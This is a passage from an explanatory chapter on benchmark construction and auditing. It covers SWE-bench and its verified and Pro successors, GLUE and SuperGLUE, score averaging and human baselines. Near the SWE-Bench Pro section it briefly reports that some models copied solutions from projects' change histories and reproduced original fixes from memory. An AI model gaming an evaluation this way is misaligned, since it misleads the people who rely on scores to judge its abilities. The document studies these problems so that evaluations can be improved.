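The next step is to find out why and how the makers built the dataset, including where they got the inputs, what they discarded, who labeled the data and what instructions the labelers had. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful list of things to check. The researchers interviewed benchmark developers, users and policymakers, drew up 46 criteria and scored 24 benchmarks against them. The criteria include whether the makers define the ability they test, explain how the task represents it, involve subject experts and state how people should and should not interpret the score. They exclude considerations that depend on how someone plans to use the benchmark, so a benchmark with a high score is well made and well documented but may still be wrong for a new question.

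Documentation describes what the makers intended, so the builder also has to read some items. The sample should be random, since the first hundred items in a file may all come from one source. It helps to answer each item before looking at its label. The builder can then note whether the input has enough information to determine the answer, whether the label is right, and whether the item involves anything on the builder's list. The builder can also note whether one could guess the answer from only part of the input, which is a sign of annotation artifacts.

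A label that is right for a dataset's original question can be wrong for a new one. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives an example from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. One MMLU task presents two short scenarios and asks the model whether each is morally wrong. The scenarios come from an older benchmark called ETHICS, which was built using text from Reddit and crowdworkers hired to write and judge scenarios. ETHICS counts a scenario as clear-cut if about 95 per cent of the workers agreed on it. As far as Stoltz and colleagues can tell, each scenario went to a handful of people in the United States, Canada and Britain, and later to ten in India. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can predict what such workers would say. Anyone presenting it as evidence of sound moral judgement would have to argue that these workers'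 majority view is the right standard.

### Estimating how many items survive

The random sample also lets the builder estimate how much of the dataset is usable. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 items and the reader finds 60 of 100 usable. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, or 1,000 to 1,400 items. The builder should repeat this estimate for each kind of item on the list, because a dataset with 1,000 usable items might have only a dozen that involve converting units.

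A dataset can contain broken items even if a random sample of it contains none. If 5 per cent of the items are broken, a random sample of 60 has a nearly 5 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of including no broken ones. A clean sample of that size therefore makes it unlikely that more than about 5 per cent of the dataset is broken, but it doesn't rule out a smaller share.

The share of bad items a builder can accept depends on how well the models do. If 5 per cent of the items reject correct answers and a model scores 50 per cent, these items account for at most a tenth of its failures. If the model scores 95 per cent, they could account for all of them. A dataset good enough for weak models can therefore become unsuitable as models improve.

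### How SWE-bench was assembled

This happened to SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built almost entirely from found data. They wanted to test models on realistic software engineering, since most coding benchmarks at the time consisted of self-contained puzzles that took a few lines to solve. They took the data from GitHub, where programmers develop software together. Users of a project report bugs or request features in posts called issues. To fix an issue, a programmer submits a change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests, which are small programs that check whether the software now behaves correctly.

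In SWE-bench, the model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, on average 438,000 lines. It then writes its own fix, or patch. The programmer's tests serve as the label. The model never sees these tests and gets credit only if its patch passes them all.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. This left 2,294 tasks, about one in 40. The process needed very little human work, so they could in principle keep adding tasks. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks.

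The checks described above would have raised two concerns. First, the paper's title refers to language models resolving "real-world GitHub issues", but the tasks are a narrow sample of these. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, a library for algebra. Together they make up 54 per cent of the benchmark.

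The tests are a more serious concern. Programmers wrote them to check their own fixes. The filtering confirmed that the tests accept those fixes, but not that they accept other correct solutions or reject wrong ones, both of which a benchmark needs.

### The 2024 audit

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, as part of its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities. Its staff noticed tasks that seemed hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the audit that OpenAI then carried out with SWE-bench's makers. They hired 93 software developers experienced in Python to examine a random sample of 1,699 tasks. OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test applicants.

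The developers rated each task from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe) on whether the issue was too vague to be fair and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long a fix would take and could report any other major problem. One task came from an issue in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, where a user asked whether the software was meant to ignore a certain setting. To pass the tests, a solution had to display a warning, in exact words, that the setting was out of date. The project's programmers had agreed on those words in a later discussion, so no model could have worked them out from the issue.

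Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them gave a 2 or a 3 on either question or reported another major problem. By this standard, 38.3 per cent of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague, and 61.1 per cent had tests that might reject valid solutions. The audit removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks in total. The rule also removes good tasks. If each developer wrongly objects to one good task in ten, only 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of good tasks survive all three. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the remaining tasks.

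About 540 tasks remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, which had solved 16 per cent of the original benchmark, solved 33.2 per cent of the new one. Part of the increase could have come from easier tasks, since the developers expected over 90 per cent of the verified tasks to take less than an hour, compared with 77.8 per cent of the original ones. OpenAI therefore compared scores among tasks of similar estimated difficulty and found that they had risen there too, so the original benchmark had underestimated the models' ability.

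### What the audit missed

The developers did not rate tasks on whether the tests would accept a wrong solution, though they could mention the problem in a comment. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) explain in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench scores a patch by running only the test files that the original programmer changed, so a patch that breaks something else in the software can pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on the verified set, in which an average of 7.8 per cent of the passing patches were wrong.

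*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a much higher figure. It searched for new tests that the original programmer's patch passes and the model's patch fails, and found one for 26.8 per cent of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified. This method assumes the programmer's patch is correct, so it may also count harmless differences in behaviour as errors. Even the lower figure is large compared with the one or two percentage points that often separate leading models.

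Some tests in SWE-bench Verified were also still too strict. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed unless the solution contained a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. The issue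 for one SymPy task described a single bug, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed, so they are much higher than they would be for a random sample. They correspond to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved every other task would score about 84 per cent. The true limit is less definite, because OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model can sometimes guess what a test requires. But with the best score at 80.9 per cent, flawed tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

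OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, a sign of contamination. It stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. Days earlier, Willison had described SWE-bench as a benchmark that laboratories love to list when they release a model. The verified set was still the default view on the official SWE-bench leaderboard that spring, and the research organisation Epoch AI lists results on its page *SWE-bench Verified* for the 484 tasks it could validate on its own computers. For the strongest models, however, attention moved to a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose scores now appear widely in announcements of new models.

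### Repairing the successor

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its makers added written requirements to each issue, but the tests still came from the projects' histories. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July after another audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. Human engineers, five per task, reviewed them separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken.

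OpenAI says that people write issues and pull requests to work with one another, often over a long discussion, so the description, code and tests do not always form a self-contained task. It asks for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

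Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired the benchmark instead. AI agents compared each description with its tests, and also studied cases in which a capable model's solution had failed. The failed solutions exposed 39 suspicious tasks that the comparison had missed, since some flaws only become visible when a model writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that the agents had flagged, about two hours each. A final review of the whole set led to many smaller corrections. The outcome depended strongly on the type of flaw:

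| Flaw | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check something missing from the description | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or its setup is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

The engineers rewrote incomplete descriptions to mention every behaviour the tests check, without revealing how the original programmer achieved it. They did not change tests to match a description and wrote almost no new ones, so they could save most tasks with incomplete descriptions but almost none with weak tests. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a solution from the new description alone. The repair counted only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

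One task was to list the applications installed on a computer. Models had reported "Sample.app" when the correct answer was "Sample", but the task description didn't require removing the ending. After the engineers added this requirement, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task.

At least one leading model has solved each of the repaired benchmark's 642 tasks, which is good evidence that they are all solvable. But the best system now solves 99.4 per cent, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the strongest models any more. It is still useful for comparing smaller and cheaper models, which score as low as 87.2 per cent. Dan and colleagues also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent, but even these do not distinguish between the top four systems.

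### Adopt, repair or build

A builder can adopt a dataset unchanged if its items cover the list in roughly the right proportions and its labels are answers to the new question. The share of broken items should also be well below the best model's error rate, and below the differences between models that the builder wants to detect. SWE-bench would have met this last condition for very few purposes, since the best model its makers tested scored 1.96 per cent and the later audit removed two thirds of the tasks.

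Re-annotating a dataset makes sense when its inputs are suitable but its labels or instructions are not. People can screen out bad items, as in SWE-bench Verified, or correct them, as in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Screening is simpler, but it needs a large supply of items and can change the mix of easy and hard ones. Correcting keeps more of the data if the annotators can tell what the right label or instruction would be. Either way, the builder should first repair a small random batch, estimate how many items will be usable, and run the best available model on the result. If the model already gets nearly everything right, repairing the rest will not produce a useful benchmark for strong models.

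Building a new dataset is the remaining option when the existing inputs lack something the claim requires, as AIME lacks large numbers, or when so many labels need replacing that little of the original would be left. Building one need not be a large project. Stoltz and colleagues argue that social scientists with a specific, limited task should build their own "specialty benchmarks", usually by labelling part of the text they are studying. They reason that general benchmarks, even good ones, tend to involve contexts very different from the researcher's.

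Such researchers also know exactly which population their items should represent. A sociologist who wants a model to find reports of protests in 200,000 newspaper articles can draw 500 at random and label them by hand. If the model labels 90 per cent of these correctly, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. If protests are rare, the sociologist will also need to label extra articles that are likely to mention one, because a model that never reports a protest would still be right about most articles. The result applies only to this collection of articles, which is all the sociologist's claim covers.

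## How GLUE and SuperGLUE were assembled and what they measured

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets into one benchmark with a single overall score and a public leaderboard. It was meant to measure the ability to understand English text in general, rather than performance on one collection of texts. About a year later, models were scoring higher than the available estimate of human performance, so *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor with eight harder tasks, two of which came from GLUE. By May 2021, models had outscored people on SuperGLUE too. Neither benchmark can separate today's leading models, but current benchmarks still use many of the same design choices.

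### Why the makers reused datasets

GLUE uses nine existing datasets. The GLUE paper explains that researchers had "implicitly agreed" that these were challenging and interesting. SuperGLUE accepted only tasks with existing public training data, to minimise the risks of newly created datasets.

GLUE combined nine datasets that the field had accepted. That acceptance is some evidence that each dataset is neither trivial nor badly flawed, but it does not show that together they test understanding of English. GLUE's creators looked for variety in genre, size and difficulty, and criticised an older collection, SentEval, because many of its tasks concerned opinions and others were nearly solved. They also listed linguistic abilities, but used the list only for a separate diagnostic set. Raji and colleagues had good reason to call GLUE a sample of convenience.

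For four of GLUE's nine tasks, the creators of the original datasets supplied test labels or test items that had never been public. Teams uploaded their predictions to a website, at most twice a day, and received scores.

The table shows where the text and the labels of each task came from. WNLI and WSC are two versions of the same puzzles.

| Task | Benchmark | What the model decides | Source of the text | Source of the labels |
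|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | GLUE | Is the sentence grammatical? | Books and articles on linguistics | The same publications |
| SST-2 | GLUE | Is the opinion positive or negative? | Film reviews | Human annotators |
| MRPC | GLUE | Do two sentences mean the same? | Online news | Human annotators |
| QQP | GLUE | Do two questions mean the same? | Users of the website Quora | Quora (the GLUE paper gives no method) |
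| STS-B | GLUE | How similar are two sentences? | Headlines, captions, NLI data | Human annotators |
| MNLI | GLUE | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | Ten sources, including speech and fiction | Crowdworkers |
| QNLI | GLUE | Does the sentence answer the question? | Wikipedia, with questions by annotators | Answers in an older dataset, SQuAD |
| RTE | Both | Does one text entail the other? | News, Wikipedia | Four annual competitions |
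| WNLI, WSC | Both | What does the pronoun refer to? | Puzzles by experts, fiction books | The puzzles' creators |
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | Is the answer yes or no? | Google searches, Wikipedia | Original dataset (the SuperGLUE paper gives no method) |
| CB | SuperGLUE | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | *Wall Street Journal*, fiction, conversations | Annotators' ratings of a writer's commitment |
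| COPA | SuperGLUE | Which event is the cause or effect? | Handwritten examples | The examples' writers |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | Which answers are true? | Seven domains, including news and fiction | Original dataset (the SuperGLUE paper gives no method) |
| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | Which name is missing? | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | The missing name itself |
| WiC | SuperGLUE | Does a word have the same sense twice? | Example sentences in dictionaries and word databases | Senses recorded in those works |

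Eight of the fifteen tasks take at least some of their text from news or Wikipedia, but only CoLA, ReCoRD and WiC use labels that clearly existed before anyone thought of testing a model. Most of the other labels were made for research, so GLUE and SuperGLUE consist largely of data originally built for narrower questions.

### Single sentences and pairs

In every GLUE task, the model receives one or two sentences and outputs a category or, in STS-B, a number. This simple format let teams enter almost any kind of model, but it also affected which models did well.

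Seven of GLUE's nine tasks involve a pair of sentences. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that this suits Transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, because a Transformer can compare every word of one sentence with every word of the other. This comparison takes too much computation for some applications. A search engine that processes a query together with each of a million documents has to run the model a million times, while a model that encodes each text separately can process the documents in advance. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different set of equally practical tasks might have encouraged other designs.

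SentEval could test only models that encode each sentence separately, which the best translation and question-answering systems of the time did not do. GLUE was deliberately designed without this restriction, but its format still excluded tasks that require reading more than two sentences.

SuperGLUE allowed whole paragraphs and questions with several correct answers, but its makers rejected tasks with complicated formats, such as QuAC, whose questions depend on an ongoing conversation. They worried that teams would build special designs for one task instead of methods that work for many.

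### Converting old datasets into new tasks

Wang and colleagues converted several datasets to fit GLUE's common format. QNLI, for example, comes from SQuAD, in which annotators wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and a model has to find the words that answer each question. For QNLI, they paired each question with single sentences from the paragraph, and the model has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. A model could have done well by picking the sentence most similar to the question, so they balanced the data so that this sentence was wrong in half of the cases. In the other half it was right, but another sentence was nearly as similar.

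The first release of QNLI had a flaw that let a model solve an easier task than the intended one, so the makers issued a corrected version. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, report that the larger version of BERT scored 1.6 percentage points higher on the corrected test set, so BERT had probably not exploited the flaw. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, however, and the human baseline still comes from the first.

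WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In one puzzle, Mark tells Pete lies about himself, Pete puts them in his book, and the text then says that "he" should have been more truthful. The reader has to work out that "he" is Mark. WNLI replaces the pronoun with each noun it could refer to, and the model judges whether the original text entails each new sentence. Because the model judges each sentence separately, it may accept both, so its score does not correspond to a score on the original puzzles.

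Researchers use a development set to choose a model's settings before the final test. WNLI also has some sentences that appear in both its training set and its development set, but with opposite labels. A model that memorises the 634 training pairs therefore gets the matching development pairs wrong. Two of the makers' own models scored 9.9 per cent on the development set, far worse than guessing.

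Many teams gave up on WNLI and submitted the more common answer for every test item, which was right 65.1 per cent of the time. Several papers argued that the task must be broken, but crowdworkers scored 95.9 per cent, and by mid-2019 some models had reached 90.4 per cent with extra training data generated by simple rules. In SuperGLUE, the task is again to decide whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun, and no sentence appears in more than one part of the data.

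Conversion can also change what a label means. For CB, annotators rated how strongly a writer or speaker was committed to the truth of a clause, and SuperGLUE uses these ratings as NLI labels. In one item, a speaker discussing an author's books says, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?" SuperGLUE labels this as contradicting the claim that someone has made a movie. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), a critique of tests of natural language understanding (NLU), argues that the label should be neutral because the speaker doesn't know. The annotators may well have rated the speaker correctly, since the speaker leans towards "no", but that is weaker than contradicting the claim.

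These cases weaken SuperGLUE's argument for using existing data, because converting a dataset makes it partly new, and the flaws that conversion adds are as unknown as those of a dataset made from scratch.

### Selecting tasks that BERT found hard

The SuperGLUE team asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected many because of licences, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. They then compared BERT with crowdworkers on the remaining tasks, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without extensive training. The table lists some of the tasks they dropped. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds.

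| Dropped task | Measure | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki: do two similar sentences mean the same? | Accuracy | 91.9 | 84 |
| Quora Insincere Questions: is the question insincere? | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| GAP: whom does the pronoun refer to? | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
| Query Well-Formedness: is the question well formed? | Accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing: does a description fit a phrase? | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 |

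SuperGLUE's makers considered even the six-point gap between model and human scores on Query Well-Formedness too small. On the tasks they kept, their best BERT-based model scored about ten points or more below people.

This kind of selection makes sense for a benchmark meant to measure improvement. Within a year, GLUE had little room left for models to improve, and a successor on which BERT already matched human performance would have been useless.

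But the selection also almost guaranteed a large gap between models and people, because the makers had removed tasks on which BERT did well and tasks on which people did badly. At launch, the best BERT-based model scored 71.5 on SuperGLUE and people scored 89.8. This gap shows that BERT had serious weaknesses, but not how far it was behind people at understanding English in general.

Some tasks may also have been wrongly excluded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how hard the crowdworkers tried, so a poorly explained task could look too hard for people or too easy for BERT. Using one model as the filter also puts that model at a disadvantage against models with different weaknesses. Similarly, ImageNot is unsuitable for testing CLIP because CLIP helped select its images.

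### Specialist knowledge and free text

SuperGLUE was meant to have tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, so it excluded medical notes and scientific papers. As a result, crowdworkers could provide the human baseline, but a high score is not evidence that a model can follow a medical report.

Every SuperGLUE task had to have an automatic score that agrees well with human judgement, which ruled out some tasks that involve writing text. ROUGE and BLEU, the usual automatic scores for summaries and translations, count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words can score badly. In both GLUE and SuperGLUE, the model only has to classify, rate or choose.

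Declerck and colleagues argue that automatic scoring excludes whole areas of language competence, perhaps including the most interesting ones. One alternative was decaNLP, also from 2018, which turned ten tasks, including summarising texts and writing database queries, into questions and answers. GLUE's makers considered it more ambitious but less immediately practical. Their choice made scoring easy and consistent, but it narrowed what GLUE measured from understanding language to recognising correct answers, mostly in ordinary or journalistic English.

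### How the average weights tasks and items

Both benchmarks reduce a model's results to one number. If there are T tasks and the model scores sₜ on task t, the overall score is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T.

If a task has two metrics, the makers average those first. They write that they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently.

SuperGLUE gives its eight tasks equal weight in the overall score, so a test item counts for much more in a small task than in a large one. WSC has 146 test items, so one more correct answer raises a model's WSC score by 100/146, or 0.68 points, and its overall score by an eighth of that, or 0.086 points. ReCoRD has 10,000 test items, so one more correct answer there raises the overall score by only 0.00125 points. A WSC item therefore counts about 68 times as much as a ReCoRD item, and twelve more correct WSC answers raise the overall score by about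 one point.

A task also has more influence on the average when scores on it vary widely. In May 2019 the leading system on GLUE was BigBird, a version of BERT trained on several tasks together. It averaged 83.9, while people averaged 87.1. On WNLI, BigBird scored 65.1 per cent, the same as always giving the more common answer, and people scored 95.9. Because the overall score averages nine tasks, this difference adds 3.4 points to people's lead, which is more than the whole lead. Without WNLI, BigBird would have averaged 86.2 and people 85.9.

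By early July the best GLUE score had risen by 4.5 points, to 88.4. Raising the WNLI score from 65.1 to 90.4 per cent adds 2.8 points to the GLUE score, so a technique for one task with 146 test items could account for more than half of the rise.

SuperGLUE shows a similar effect. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) reports average scores from May 2021 of 90.3 for the model DeBERTa and 89.8 for people. Yet people scored higher on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa led on BoolQ, ReCoRD and MultiRC, and its 9.1-point lead on MultiRC alone added 1.1 points to its average, more than twice its overall lead.

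### How rankings change with the tasks and the average

Shavrina and Malykh object to the ordinary average because it lets a model offset a bad result on one task with good results on others. They recommend the geometric mean, among others, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. For scores of 50 and 100, the ordinary average is 75 and the geometric mean is 70.7. When they recalculated the leaderboards, the human baseline rose from third to first place on SuperGLUE and from sixteenth to first on GLUE. They concluded that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

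The order on SuperGLUE reversed because Shavrina and Malykh included the benchmark's two diagnostic sets, which do not count towards the official score, not because they changed the type of average. With all ten sets, people score higher than DeBERTa even on the ordinary average, by 89.4 to 88.3. With only the eight official tasks, DeBERTa is still ahead on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1. On GLUE, the models' new averages appear to include a diagnostic score that is missing from the human average, which makes the comparison unfair to the models.

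The geometric mean also has a practical problem. Some of the metrics can be zero or negative, and a single zero makes the mean zero.

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the choice of tasks affects a model ranking. They took the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated the ranking for every subset of tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and these produced six different winners. For the top three or top five models, nearly 60 of the 70 subsets gave different rankings. Many of the models were variations on the Transformer, so some of these differences may be between models that are nearly equal. But leaderboards often rank such models, so a team that finishes first may owe its place to the choice of tasks.

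Adding more kinds of tasks does not solve the problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. One condition is that the order of two candidates should not depend on whether a third one runs. The theorem covers benchmarks that combine rankings, but GLUE and SuperGLUE use averages, so Zhang and Hardt looked for a comparable weakness in benchmarks that average scores.

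A change to a benchmark can alter which model has the highest average score, even if the order of the models on each task stays the same. Suppose model A scores 90 on one task and 70 on another, and model B scores 80 and 78. A leads on average, by 80 to 79. Now suppose the first task has two possible answers, and someone replaces 30 per cent of its labels with random ones. A's expected score on that task falls to 0.7 × 90 + 15 = 78 and B's to 0.7 × 80 + 15 = 71. A is still better at the first task, but by 7 points instead of 10, and B now leads on average, by 74.5 to 74.

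Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could alter the rankings on seven benchmarks that average scores, including GLUE and SuperGLUE. They ran a similar test, adding irrelevant models, on eleven benchmarks that combine rankings. The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the less stable the overall ranking was. Zhang and Hardt looked for the largest possible disturbance, so ordinary noise will usually change the rankings less. Their result still poses a problem for measuring general ability. A benchmark whose tasks all agree is close to a single task, but if the tasks disagree, the winner depends on weights that nobody has justified. In that case, the separate scores, which GLUE's website also published, are a better basis for choosing a model.

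### How the makers measured people

Nangia and Bowman produced the human score for GLUE by hiring crowdworkers, who read brief instructions for a task and practised on 20 items. Workers needed at least 65 per cent of these right to continue, but this was a weak test because they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task, or 145 for WNLI, and the majority label counted as the human answer. The average score was 87.1. BERT scored 80.5 at the time, and XLNet reached 88.4 by early July 2019.

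Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative, and the QQP results show why. People scored 59.5 F1, more than 12 points below BERT and BigBird. The researchers had no access to the material used to create the dataset and could not find simple instructions that matched its labels. The crowdworkers had to infer Quora's idea of equivalent questions from 20 examples, while the models could learn it from 364,000. With only 500 training examples, BERT's F1 score fell to 51.2, below the crowdworkers' score.

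Averaged over QQP's two metrics, BigBird beat people by 11.2 points, which adds 1.2 points to the GLUE average. A model that kept this lead and only matched people on the other eight tasks would beat them overall by almost exactly XLNet's margin in July. "Above human performance" on GLUE therefore meant doing better than beginners, and a good part of the difference could come from knowing one dataset's conventions.

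Experts also did better than crowdworkers on at least one task, CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical. The majority answers of five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3 on a correlation measure, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers.

SuperGLUE takes its human scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier papers. For the other tasks, crowdworkers first practised on up to 30 items, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker continued. Five workers then labelled each of 100 test items per task, or every test item for WSC, and the majority label counted as the human answer.

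By 2023 the human baselines ranked eighth on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. Declerck and colleagues give several reasons to distrust this comparison between people and models. Most human scores are based on a fraction of the test set, only 3 per cent for BoolQ, while models had to answer all of it. For most tasks five people voted on each answer, but the WiC score is an average of individual scores, which is usually lower. Pay also differed, with ReCoRD's annotators earning about $3.60 an hour and those hired for SuperGLUE $23.75.

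Wrong labels are a more serious problem than a small sample or low pay, because they favour models that trained on data with the same mistakes. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is labelled correct and "The object's mass" is labelled incorrect. In a BoolQ item, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the passage, but the labelled answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. A small random sample makes the human score less certain but does not bias it. Low pay may have made people careless, though Declerck and colleagues have no experiment to show that it did.

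The critics selected these examples by hand and do not estimate how common such errors are. But the examples come from tasks with suspiciously low human scores, including MultiRC, which gave DeBERTa its lead over people in 2021. Declerck and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks did not establish superhuman performance, but that the evidence does not show people to be better either.

### The diagnostic set

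GLUE's makers wrote one part of the benchmark themselves. For each linguistic feature on their list, such as double negation, they looked for a suitable sentence in news, Wikipedia, Reddit or academic papers. They edited it to make a pair of sentences that differed as little as possible, then labelled the pair in both directions, which gave 1,100 NLI items in total. They also confirmed that models could not guess the labels from the hypothesis alone.

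One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird" and "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying." Someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still, so the first sentence entails the second. The second does not entail the first, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a model that only checks for overlap will get one direction wrong.

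Six language researchers labelled 100 items from the diagnostic set and scored 0.80 on average, on a correlation measure where guessing gives about 0 and perfect answers give 1. By mid-2019, models had passed the human average on GLUE, but the best of them scored only 0.42 on the diagnostic set.

Using experts for the diagnostic test and crowdworkers for the main one does not explain the contrast. SuperGLUE reduced the labels to two and gave the diagnostic set to crowdworkers, who scored 0.77 on a closely related measure.

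More likely, the reused datasets contain too few cases where negation reverses the direction of entailment for errors on them to affect the average much. For example, "I have dogs" entails "I have pets", but "I have no pets" entails "I have no dogs". The GLUE paper reported that its early models detected such substitutions but often got the direction wrong. In 2019, the best models still scored below chance on this type of item.

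The diagnostic set's creators chose items to cover particular features, and they warn that the score does not predict how well a model will do in an application. They offered the set as a tool for finding errors and comparing models, and left it out of the overall score. In 2023, four of the top five systems on SuperGLUE scored between 67.8 and 72.9 on the diagnostic set, compared with 76.6 for humans. The first-place system scored −0.4, no better than guessing, perhaps because its developers had not prepared for a test that didn't count toward the overall score.

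SuperGLUE's second diagnostic set, Winogender, tests for gender bias. Its items come in pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, and the parity score is the percentage of pairs for which a model gives the same answer to both items. A model that gives the same answer to every item gets a perfect parity score, so a high score alone is not evidence of low bias. BERT's parity score was 97.8, but its accuracy was only 51.7 per cent, about as good as guessing. SuperGLUE therefore requires both numbers, and notes that even a good result cannot show that a model is free of bias.

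### What a current index repeats

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score. The tests fall into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each counting for 25 per cent. As with GLUE and SuperGLUE, the score depends on how the tests are weighted, though the company gives some tests within a category more weight than others.

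Items again have very different weights. CritPt, a science test with 40 questions in the index, and HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions about knowledge and reasoning, each count for 10 per cent of the index. One CritPt question is therefore worth 0.25 percentage points, 25 times as much as one HLE-Diamond question, which is worth 0.01. The 40 CritPt questions are a hard subset of 70, so difficulty also helps decide what the index includes. The tests are primarily in English, like those in the two older benchmarks.

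The index also drops other restrictions: it includes specialist science, and models have to produce files, change software and answer questions in their own words. Test programs score some of this work, and language models judge much of the rest. Artificial Analysis considers the index more useful for comparing models than any other single measure, but says it may not suit every purpose. Someone choosing a model for programming can ignore the total and look at the two coding tests, which make up only a quarter of it.

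## Choosing who or what produces the examples

Anyone who needs new items has to choose a source for them. GLUE's creators wrote its diagnostic items themselves, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI, and people using Google supplied the questions in BoolQ. The choice affects which abilities the items test and how easily a model can guess the answers without those abilities.

### Four criteria for a benchmark

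In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) propose four criteria for benchmarks of language understanding. At the time, they believed no benchmark for a difficult, general task met all four.

Their first criterion is validity. If one model clearly outscores another, it should really be better at the task. The items must therefore cover the full range of language in the chosen domain and test every behaviour the task involves. They must also have so few artifacts that no model can approach human scores by exploiting them.

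Labels must also be reliable. Careless annotators and vague instructions cause errors, but careful people can also disagree. For example, Bowman and Dahl expect most Americans to say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but note that some regulators have argued that it does.

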